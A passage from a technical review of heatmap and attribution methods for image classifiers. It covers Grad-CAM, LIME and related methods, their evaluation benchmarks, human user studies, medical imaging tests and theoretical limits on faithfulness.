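The formula does not guarantee heat on the dog, because the remainder can be negative there and cancel it. Across five heatmap methods, the correlation between the cosine and the amount of heat for absent objects was only 0.18 to 0.35. Whether the explanation is at fault is also debatable. If CLIP gives "cat" a fairly high score for this photograph because dogs and cats look alike, a map that marks the dog is faithful to that score. The map misleads only someone who takes it as a sign that CLIP detected a cat.

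As a remedy, Bilgiç and colleagues propose orthogonal semantic projection (OSP), which removes from the embedding of "cat" whatever it shares with related words. A language model supplies 40 related words for each class, including things that look similar or often appear in the same photograph, and broader and narrower categories. OSP repeatedly picks the word that best matches what is left of the embedding, and removes everything that the words picked so far can account for. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.6, 0.8), removing "dog" leaves (0, 0.8), which OSP rescales to (0, 1).

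With a single related word, OSP is almost the same as Finer-CAM. Subtracting $\cos\theta$ times the "dog" embedding from the "cat" embedding changes CLIP's score in the same way as subtracting $\cos\theta$ times the score for "dog", so OSP is Finer-CAM with $\gamma = \cos\theta$. The average cosine between two ImageNet classes is 0.59, close to Finer-CAM's default $\gamma$ of 0.6.

Bilgiç and colleagues tested OSP on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, comparing maps for an object in the picture with maps for an absent one. Their main measure, AUROC, is 100 if every pixel on the object scores higher than every background pixel and every pixel in the absent object's map, and 50 if the scores are random. OSP raised the average AUROC across nine combinations of heatmap method and network from 70.7 to 75.5. For Grad-CAM with CLIP, AUROC rose from 65.4 to 71.8.

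The improvement came mostly from better maps of objects that were present. Their average overlap with the outlines rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. The overlap for absent objects should have fallen, but it went from 40.1% to 40.3% and increased in four of the nine combinations. The paper's claim that OSP eliminates such false signals "by construction" holds only for the words it removes, and only as far as the heatmap method is linear. OSP did not seem to reduce faithfulness. When the researchers scored the altered photographs with the original text embeddings, Grad-CAM's insertion score rose slightly, from 24.5 to 24.7, and its deletion score fell from 20.5 to 19.6.

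They also ran a study with 200 people from 21 countries, using 1,500 heatmaps made from 50 photographs that each contained at least two different objects. For each photograph, five methods, with and without OSP, produced heatmaps for two objects in the picture and one that was absent. Each participant saw 31 heatmaps, one of them to check attention, and said which of the two objects the model was focusing on, or neither. Participants were right significantly more often with OSP, and they reported more confidence and trust. The effect on accuracy was not large. According to the published statistics, OSP accounted for about 7% of the variation, leaving aside the differences between the five methods.

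The set-up also favoured OSP. For this study, Bilgiç and colleagues replaced the long list of related words with the three objects from each trial, so the map for "dog" left out whatever "dog" shared with "horse" and "sheep". This makes it easier to choose between a dog and a horse, but someone investigating an unexpected prediction usually doesn't know which alternatives to remove.

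## 2019–2026: Tests with a known answer and tests with people

Many comparisons of heatmap methods, including the one by Bilgiç and colleagues, score a map by its overlap with an object that somebody has outlined. But an outline only shows where the object is, and the network may rely on evidence elsewhere in the image. Some researchers have therefore built networks and images for which they know in advance what a correct map may mark. Others have asked whether people can do anything useful with the maps.

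### Why object outlines are a poor standard

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the energy-based pointing game, a common way to score how well a heatmap overlaps the object. The score is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the object's box, regardless of where the brightest point is. Photographs in which the object fills most of the frame are unsuitable because almost any map would score well on them.

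Even on suitable photographs, the score leaves out the network. Suppose that one classifier recognises wolves by the animal and another by the snow around it, and that each gets two maps:

| | Map marks the wolf | Map marks the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the wolf | Faithful, high score | Unfaithful, low score |
| Network uses the snow | Unfaithful, high score | Faithful, low score |

The score is the same for both networks, so it doesn't show whether a map is faithful. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method could raise its score by favouring the foreground, whatever the model does. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also acknowledge both kinds of mismatch, so they report deletion and insertion scores alongside localisation.

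The problem also arises with classifiers that were not made bad on purpose. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a widely used collection of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A network trained on these scans may use evidence from both inside and outside the tumour, so a new method that highlights the tumour more strongly could produce a less faithful map.

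One solution is to replace the network with a formula. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses an "ideal" model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible:

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of visible pixels and $G$ is the set of pixels in the object. If half the cat is visible, the output is 0.5. The object's outline is now the right answer by definition, but the test can't be applied to Grad-CAM because the formula has no feature maps. Every pixel of the object counts equally and independently, so the test mostly measures how closely a method's patches follow the outline. It leaves out the interactions between patches that make deep networks hard to explain.

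### Four photographs in one grid

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) used real networks and controlled what could affect the networks' scores. They started from an existing test, the grid pointing game, which joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid. The test takes a heatmap for one of the four classes and measures the share of positive heat that falls on that class's photograph. A perfect heatmap scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99.

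This still leaves some doubt about the right answer. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog's fur may raise the score for the first breed, because the network sees the whole grid. A map that marks both dogs could then be faithful.

Rao and colleagues removed this possibility in their own test, DiFull. They ran each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own copy of the classification layers. The score for the top left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three, and any heat on them is a mistake. They also put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner, to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class.

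Grad-CAM failed this test for the same reason that it marked both animals in the earlier fur-filter example. It gives each filter a single weight, so if a filter responds equally to the butterflies in both photographs, the map marks both equally and scores 0.5. If the grid had contained only one butterfly, the map would have scored 1 and the test would have missed the error.

The experiments used 2,000 heatmaps per method and test. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid, where each class appears once, but worse on DiFull. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, which also use one weight per feature map, scored lower on DiFull too. LayerCAM, which has a weight for every cell, did not have this problem. These results agree with the test in which a network could not use the bottom of the image.

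Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were almost perfect on DiFull, because no gradient can flow to the disconnected photographs. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. RISE did poorly because its random masks cover pixels in several photographs at once, and pixels that share a mask get the same credit. Rao and colleagues did not test LIME.

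They call DiFull a coarse sanity check, which is about right, because it can't test whether a method highlights the right part of the correct photograph. Guided Backpropagation passes even though it largely redraws the picture, because here it can only redraw the photograph connected to the output being explained. But failing DiFull is clear evidence against a method, since the network can't have caused the failure.

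Rao and colleagues got much the same results with DiPart, a less artificial version in which each classification layer also receives a little information from beyond the edge of its own photograph.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues also showed that many published comparisons are unfair. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it has to explain only the classification layers above, but they apply Integrated Gradients to the pixels, where it has to explain the entire network. The older comparisons between Grad-CAM and the plain gradient have the same problem.

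To compare the methods fairly, they applied each one at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. On the ordinary grid, Integrated Gradients was noisy at the input and put almost as much heat outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last layer it was about as good as Grad-CAM, and so was the product of input and gradient, which at that layer is the product HiResCAM uses. Grad-CAM failed at the input of VGG-19, where it marked edges in all four photographs and typically scored below a uniform map. The pattern held across seven networks.

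Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in localisation therefore comes from the layer it is applied to rather than from how it weights feature maps. Rao and colleagues recommend the other two methods at the last layer as alternatives when a coarse map is enough, because they localise about as well there and also pass DiFull.

A map at the input can also localise well if it is blurred, at the expense of detail. Blurring the Integrated Gradients map over a window of 257 pixels, on a grid 448 pixels wide, made it localise better than Grad-CAM on VGG-19. It also raised the correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.3 to 0.78, meaning they tended to succeed and fail on the same images. This suggests that the speckle in such maps hides a coarse pattern that is quite accurate. However, blurring the product of input and gradient helped on VGG-19 but not on networks with batch normalisation, a common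 step that recentres the responses between layers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation scored highest overall, at every layer, but only with settings that strongly favour positive contributions. With settings that treat positive and negative contributions nearly equally, it did poorly at the input. Rao and colleagues also showed that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make the method mark pixels that have no influence, so they advise caution despite the high scores.

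### Planting the cause of a prediction

A backdoor is a hidden rule trained into a network. To plant one, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and labels them all as, say, "airliner". The network still classifies normal photographs correctly, but it classifies any image containing the trigger as "airliner". Backdoors are a security threat, but they are also useful for testing heatmaps, because the tester knows that the trigger caused the prediction.

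Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, turned this into a test called BackX:

1. Train a network with a backdoor.
2. Add the trigger to a photograph of a cat, so that the network answers "airliner".
3. Compute a heatmap for "airliner".
4. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the original photograph.
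5. Check whether the network still answers "airliner", and how much of the trigger was among the replaced pixels.

With a good map, replacing only a few pixels removes the trigger. The replacement pixels come from a real photograph of the same scene, which avoids the grey holes left by earlier tests. The test also avoids a problem with ROAR, which trains a new network after the maps have been made.

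Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. When the trigger was a half-transparent watermark, methods that score single pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM. Gradient-based methods were best on CIFAR-10, while Integrated Gradients and its relatives were best on traffic signs and more consistent across the datasets. Guided Grad-CAM was much better than Grad-CAM on all three. However, Yang and colleagues describe their version of Guided Grad-CAM as combining Grad-CAM with the plain gradient. If so, the result is only weak evidence about the original, which uses Guided Backpropagation.

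They left out LIME and other methods that hide parts of the image, citing their unreliability and cost.

The ranking also depends on how each method is used. Gradient-based methods found the trigger better when the signs of the values were ignored, and Grad-CAM did better explaining probabilities than scores. Yang and colleagues gave each type of method the settings that suited it. This is reasonable for comparing methods at their best, but Grad-CAM may do worse when applied in the usual way, to the score.

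More generally, planted features may be too easy to find. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that heatmaps tend to follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. If so, tests with conspicuous artificial features would overstate how well the methods work. The BackX results are somewhat reassuring, because making the trigger more visible did not make it easier for the methods to find. Yang and colleagues also used invisible triggers that differed from image to image. Pixel-level methods still did very well, and Grad-CAM came closer to them than it had with the watermark.

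A backdoor is an unusually simple cause of a prediction, because one pattern decides the answer on its own. A network that recognises a tiger cat probably combines stripes, ears and many other features. A method is clearly flawed if it can't find a planted trigger, but it may still fail on ordinary predictions even if it can.

### Can people predict what the network will do?

A correct map may still be useless to the person looking at it. In the early user studies of LIME and Grad-CAM, people tried to spot a bad classifier or name the class being explained. Later studies have more often had people predict the network's behaviour, which is a stricter test of understanding.

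*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from tests with people. Colin and others found in 2022 that Grad-CAM helped people predict the outputs of one of three classifiers but not the other two. Khadivpour and others found similar accuracy with Grad-CAM and LIME, but had only 20 participants, who each made five predictions per condition. Grad-CAM beat LIME in a game-based study by Morrison and others.

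Kares and colleagues ran a larger experiment comparing Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME. The 166 people in their analysis were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw heatmaps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs of one ImageNet class with their heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and predicted whether it would classify each of six more photographs correctly.

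The table shows their average errors together with three of the seven mathematical scores that Kares and colleagues computed for the same maps.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
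| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of heat inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over Guided Backpropagation on single photographs was not statistically significant. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Guided Backpropagation did best only on the mathematical scores, ranking first on four of the seven, although Kares and colleagues had predicted that it would do best with people.

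The differences between the methods are small, and none of the groups did well. ResNet-50 is right on about three quarters of ImageNet's photographs, so if the experiment's photographs were typical, someone who ignored the heatmaps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped.

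The way the maps were displayed may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. Kares and colleagues tried to limit this effect by showing every group the original photograph above the map.

They also checked whether the mathematical scores predicted which classes people would judge well. People made better estimates on classes with better deletion scores for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and on classes with more heat inside the object's box for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. But several other associations were in the opposite direction. With LIME, for example, people did worse on classes with better insertion scores. Kares and colleagues conclude that such scores can't replace user studies. That seems right, but the individual associations deserve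 little weight because they rest on only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for some classes being harder to judge.

### Ratings of trust and clarity

Other recent studies measure plausibility by asking people to judge the maps. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of a painting they considered relevant to a phrase such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked the heatmaps of seven methods, including Grad-CAM. Such a ranking shows which maps agree with human viewers, but the network may well have based its prediction on something else.

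*MorphoSHAP* (2026) has a more objective task, with a right answer. Its 43 participants saw a heatmap and a masked photograph and had to name the object. But this tests whether the visible part is enough for a person to recognise the object, and a network might need a different part.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) show how far people's ratings of saliency maps can diverge from the quality of the network. They made plain gradient maps for three versions of the same network. One had ordinary training, another had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and the third added a step that smooths the feature maps. Then 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated the maps from 1 to 5, without knowing which network each map came from.

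| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information to understand the model's decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

The students trusted the classifications of the two less accurate networks more. One could defend that preference because adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but the students couldn't see this from the maps. They commented on noise and on how well the maps matched the object. Their ratings show that experienced people will trust a classification more because its heatmap looks tidier. The ratings don't mean that the smoothed maps are misleading, because Bhusal and colleagues also ran the ROAD removal test and found that these maps were generally about as faithful as those from adversarial training alone.

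### Chest X-rays: the method or the model?

In medicine, heatmaps are supposed to help doctors decide whether to believe a prediction. Researchers tested seven heatmap methods on 668 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and three others drew their own outlines to show how closely human experts match it.

Grad-CAM generally localised best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the experts'. The brightest point on its heatmap fell inside the outlined finding 29% less often than the point the experts chose. Its overlap was higher than the experts' on two findings, including consolidation, a clouding of the lung with no sharp border.

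The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower. In general, it did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. The coarse grid is a likely cause, because the software stretched a 14 × 14 map over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. Grad-CAM also localised better when the network was more confident.

These results show that doctors shouldn't use Grad-CAM to find a small lesion, but they don't show that the maps were unfaithful. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the network was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.969 out of 1, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines can't show whether Grad-CAM failed to mark the device that the network had used, or correctly marked something else in the X-ray that the network had used to recognise patients with devices.

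### Brain scans with a known answer

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, added artificial tumours to their tests. They studied networks that sort gliomas, a type of brain tumour, into low and high grade. The networks took in four kinds of MRI scan of the same brain, which show different properties of the tissue. One neurosurgeon told them that 90% of the time spent reading such scans goes on one kind, T1C. A useful explanation therefore has to identify both the right scan and the right place on it.

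The known-answer test used synthetic tumours, round for low grade and irregular for high grade. The tumour's shape on the T1C scan always matched the label, while its shape on the FLAIR scan matched it 70% of the time. When the two shapes disagreed, the trained network followed T1C in about 99% of cases, so a faithful map should mark the tumour on the T1C scan.

Jin and colleagues scored 16 methods by the share of each map's T1C heat that fell on the tumour. On real scans, they also ran a removal test, which compares each method with removing parts in random order, and asked six neurosurgeons how well the maps matched their clinical judgement. Higher is better in all three columns:

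| Method | Artificial tumours | Removal test | Doctors' rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

No method reached 0.5 on the artificial tumours. The rankings also differ sharply between columns. LIME was the best of the 16 methods on the removal test and one of the worst on the artificial tumours. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the scan, got the doctors' highest rating but put only 3% of its heat on the artificial tumours. Part of the difference may arise because the artificial-tumour test used a separate network, a DenseNet-121.

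Guided Backpropagation's first place is surprising, because the method is known for highlighting anything with clear edges. The score measures only how heat is distributed within the T1C scan, so a method would not be penalised for also highlighting the irrelevant tumour on the FLAIR scan. An artificial tumour is also the kind of conspicuous feature that *Feature salience* warns about. The score also penalises coarse methods fairly heavily, since the two grades differed in the shape of the tumour's edge and any heat that spilled over that edge counted as wrong.

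Grad-CAM also can't show a doctor which of the four scans mattered. The network merges the scans in its first layer and Grad-CAM works from the last layer, so it can produce only one map for all four.

Jin and colleagues concluded that all 16 methods failed both of their clinical requirements. The maps had to be faithful, and their plausibility had to help doctors recognise wrong predictions. To test the second requirement on real scans, they measured how well each map marked the tumour on the scans that mattered, then compared the results for correct and incorrect predictions. For most methods the two groups differed significantly, but they overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly have told from one map whether the prediction was correct.

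The doctors' ratings are weak evidence because there were only six raters, five of them still in training, and they agreed little more than they would have by chance. But five of the six said they would look at a heatmap to verify the AI's decision. Jin and colleagues noticed that doctors tended to assume a heatmap showed exactly how the model had decided, and so accepted or rejected the model's prediction depending on whether the heatmap looked sensible.

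## 2019–2026: Which demands conflict by proof, and which only in practice

Researchers have proved several conflicts between demands on an explanation, but these are narrower than the conflict the LIME and Grad-CAM papers described in 2016. According to those papers, a completely faithful explanation would have to be the whole model. If so, no readable heatmap can show exactly how a model decided. The Grad-CAM paper concluded that faithfulness and interpretability "naturally" trade off against each other.

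### The whole-model argument

The argument is certainly right in part, because nobody can reconstruct a network from its heatmap. A 14 × 14 heatmap with 256 shades can take only a finite number of forms, while a network's weights can vary continuously, so many different networks must share the same heatmap. The same is true of any explanation short enough to read.

But few people want to reconstruct the network. Someone may only want to know whether "tiger cat" stays the top answer when a grey patch covers the cat's head. Running the network once gives a yes or no, which is short, easy to understand and perfectly faithful. HiResCAM's maps are also as easy to read as Grad-CAM's, even on the networks where they are provably exact.

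A weaker version of the trade-off holds for LIME. The best surrogate with eleven superpixels can't fit worse than the best one with ten, because the eleventh weight can be zero. So a longer explanation can always be at least as faithful, but it isn't always more faithful. For example, if a model only adds up the effects of three superpixels, three weights describe it exactly. A less faithful explanation isn't always clearer, either. An outline of the cat traced by hand is much less faithful than HiResCAM's map but no easier to read.

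An accurate explanation of a model's prediction for one photograph may still reveal little about its predictions for others. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies how much a user who already knows something about a model learns from an explanation. It finds that common explanations are uninformative without assumptions about the model, or with only weak ones, but become informative if the user can assume that the model is robust or simple.

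For example, suppose the gradient of the score for one pixel is 0.02. If the model could be any function, the user can't predict how the score will change when the pixel becomes one unit brighter. With the same explanation, a user who also knows that the gradient changes by at most 0.01 per unit can predict that the score will rise by between 0.015 and 0.025.

### Completeness against local dependence

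A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay active, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, considered two properties that a heatmap should have on such a network:

- Weak dependence: the heatmap stays the same for all images in one linear region, since the network applies the same weights to all of them.
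- Completeness: one can work out the class score from the heatmap and the image. In a second version, one can work out the difference from a baseline's score, using the baseline's heatmap as well.

They proved that no method with one score per input can have both properties in general. With $D$ inputs, the network has $D$ weights and one constant in each region, but the heatmap has only $D$ numbers. Two different networks must therefore share a heatmap. Take the one-input networks $2x + 1$ and $2x + 5$, and suppose the heatmap shows the weight, 2, for both. At $x = 1$ the outputs are 3 and 7, and nobody can tell from the heatmap which is right. (The proof tacitly assumes that the scores change continuously with the weights. Otherwise one could interleave the digits of the weight and the constant in a single number, but such a score would be unreadable.)

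The conflict disappears if the network has no constants, or if the image and the baseline lie in the same linear region. Neither condition usually holds in practice.

Integrated Gradients is complete, so it has to give up weak dependence. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither input exceeds 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both do. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

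| Input | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same formula applies at all three points, and $x_1$ always has three times the slope of $x_2$, yet the ranking reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is less odd given that Integrated Gradients measures how the output built up along the path from the baseline, and $x_2$ did contribute more on the first part of that path. The plain gradient measures what a small change would do at the current point. Both measures are valid, but a reader who confuses them will misinterpret the result.

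They solved this by scoring the network's constants as well as its inputs. For $2x + 1$ at $x = 1$, the input gets 2 and the constant gets 1, which add up to the output. This full-gradient representation has both properties, but it includes a score for every constant in the network, so it no longer fits on a heatmap. Their method FullGrad combines the scores into one map for display, and that map is no longer guaranteed to have both properties.

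LIME can't have both properties either, and it has neither. Its weights depend on the pixel values even when the model is linear, and they don't determine how much the output changes. For example, the detector of a five-part shape gets the same weights as a model that adds 1/16 for each visible part, but hiding the whole shape lowers the detector's output by 1 and the other model's by only 0.31. Grad-CAM's maps also vary within a linear region, because the method multiplies its weights by the feature maps. In networks that end in global average pooling, its values before the final ReLU add up to the class score (apart from any constant), so in these networks it makes the same trade-off as Integrated Gradients.

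### No best neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight explanation methods do the same thing in different places. Each fits a linear model to the network on a set of altered inputs, matching either the network's outputs or its slopes. These are six of the eight:

| Method | Altered inputs on which it matches the network |
|---|---|
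| Plain gradient | The original with a vanishingly small amount of noise |
| SmoothGrad | The original with more noise |
| Integrated Gradients | Every stage of the fade from black |
| Occlusion | The original with one part hidden at a time |
| LIME | Random parts hidden, with more weight on versions close to the original |
| Kernel SHAP | Random parts hidden, with most weight on versions where almost everything or almost nothing is visible |

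They then proved that no explanation is good on every such set. Let $d$ be the largest error that even the best simple model must make somewhere:

$$d = \min_{g}\,\max_{x}\,|f(x) - g(x)|$$

However well an explanation fits around the original input, its largest error is at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood of that input. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to the input where the explanation is most wrong.

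For example, let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to explain it at $x = 0.5$. The line $g(x) = x$ equals $f$ for all positive inputs, but is off by 1 at $x = -1$. The best line over the whole range, $x/2 + 1/4$, is never off by more than 0.25, so $d$ is 0.25, but it is a worse explanation than $g$ near 0.5.

The theorem is quite weak. It guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but the inputs in it may not matter to anyone, and if the model is itself linear, $d$ is 0 and the theorem is trivial. The experiments matter more in practice. On a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when they set these features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient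 did best when they added random noise instead. A removal test therefore favours methods that alter inputs in the same way as the test, as RISE's deletion scores had suggested.

The theorem applies directly to LIME's surrogates. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM because, they say, such methods produce attributions that don't depend on the model. That reason is doubtful, since Grad-CAM's maps did change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. A better reason is that Grad-CAM averages slopes over a feature map and drops negative values, so its heatmap doesn't come from finding a best-fit approximation.

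### Attributions that do no better than guessing

The most serious result concerns SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model behaves near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls when one feature increases. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

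One input is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $x$ | $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ |
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of raising $x$ slightly | Output rises | Output falls |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the whole difference in output, which is 1 for both models. Yet the models differ in exactly the respect the user wants to know about. The general proof uses the same trick. It fixes any chosen behaviour near the input, then changes the model's behaviour further away to give the attribution any chosen value.

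The user's reliability is measured by the chance of recognising a model that rises and the chance of recognising one that falls, each in the worst case over all models of that kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two chances can't add up to more than 1, the total a coin toss achieves. The result holds when the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of models includes certain simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

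A worst case over all possible networks might never arise in training, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image test concerned the effect of changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range, and people rarely use heatmaps to learn that.

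The theorem does not cover LIME, whose weights need not add up to the change in output. The version of LIME in the experiments added random noise to pixels instead of hiding superpixels, so its poor results on images are weak evidence about the usual version. LIME still has a similar weakness, as the three models of a cat's head and body showed. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM either, and the experiments did not include it. Grad-CAM's values do add up in networks with global average pooling, but there the class score is a linear function of the feature maps, and attributions are reliable for linear models.

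For very small changes, the plain gradient provably gives the right answer. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Ten pixels of a watermark need about 20,000 trials, which is more than LIME's default of 1,000, but a modern graphics processor can easily run that many.

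### One ranking for many retrained models

In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved that three demands on a ranking of features conflict, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The ranking should be faithful, meaning that it follows each model's attribution scores; stable, meaning that retraining the model does not change it; and complete, which here means only that it ranks every pair of features without ties.

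Their example is a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, two strongly correlated features. SHAP may rank either one first, depending on the random training seed. Suppose SHAP ranks income higher for one trained model and the debt ratio higher for another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which contradicts the second model's scores and completes the proof.

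The proof assumes that retraining can reverse the order in which two features are ranked. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this, although the paper's title and abstract suggest that it does. If income predicts defaults much better than the debt ratio does, every trained model may rank income first, and then one ranking satisfies all three demands. For two features that are interchangeable in the data, Caraker and colleagues argue that ordinary training reverses the order about half the time. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

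"Faithful" here means only that the ranking matches the attribution scores, whether or not those scores match the model. The theorem would therefore hold even for a method that produced misleading scores.

Caraker and colleagues resolve the conflict by averaging the SHAP scores of many retrained models and allowing ties. On artificial data, two single models ranked a pair of correlated features in opposite orders 16–19% of the time, while two averages of 25 models did so 3–4% of the time. The average describes what models of this type tend to learn. A customer who was refused a loan needs an explanation of the particular model that refused it, so stability across retraining is the wrong requirement in that case.

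The theorem is stated for a feature's importance over a whole dataset, but its proof doesn't depend on that, so the result also applies to explanations of single images. If two retrained networks recognise the same tiger cat, one mainly by its ears and the other mainly by its stripes, no single ranking of superpixels or heatmap cells can be faithful to both. This limits both LIME and Grad-CAM, though either can still explain one network correctly as far as the theorem is concerned.

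### Class discrimination and resolution

None of these theorems involves class discrimination or resolution, and these two demands don't inherently conflict with faithfulness. In a linear classifier with a weight for every pixel and class, for example, multiplying each pixel by its weight for "cat" gives that pixel's exact contribution to the "cat" score. The resulting heatmap is faithful, specific to the class and as detailed as the photograph.

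In deep networks, the demands conflict because of steps in particular methods. For example, Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight, Guided Backpropagation drops negative signals, and LIME approximates the network with a linear model. Finer detail can't itself make a map less informative, since a fine map could repeat a coarse one by giving neighbouring pixels the same value.

### Judging an explanation by its question

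Several of these researchers concluded that one should first decide what an explanation is for. Han and colleagues consider it futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, and Bilodeau and colleagues want researchers to define the user's task before choosing a method.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, classify the questions a user may ask about a prediction in two ways. A question may be simple, as in "Why husky?", or comparative, as in "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". It may also concern a single class or a group of classes, as in "Why dog?". Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all address the simple question about a single class. Finer-CAM, which explains a difference between two class scores, is closer to the comparative question.

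The question can decide which heatmap is better. Suppose one map for a photograph of a husky marks the whole head and another marks only the blue eyes. With invented probabilities, blacking out the marked region might give:

| Region blacked out | "Husky" | "Shih-tzu" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Whole head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Eyes only | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The head matters more to "Why husky?", because hiding it lowers the husky probability the most. The eyes matter more to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", because hiding them reverses the order of the two breeds. One of the new measures Elisha and colleagues propose tracks this difference as more of the marked region is hidden. The usual deletion score measures only the husky probability, so it would rate the map that marks the head higher for both questions.

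The opposing view is that faithfulness comes before everything else. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that to be meaningful, an explanation "must at least be *locally faithful*", and Moore and Paris had also put fidelity first. A heatmap that wrongly marks a wolf's muzzle is unacceptable even if it is sharp, specific to the class and suited to the user's question.

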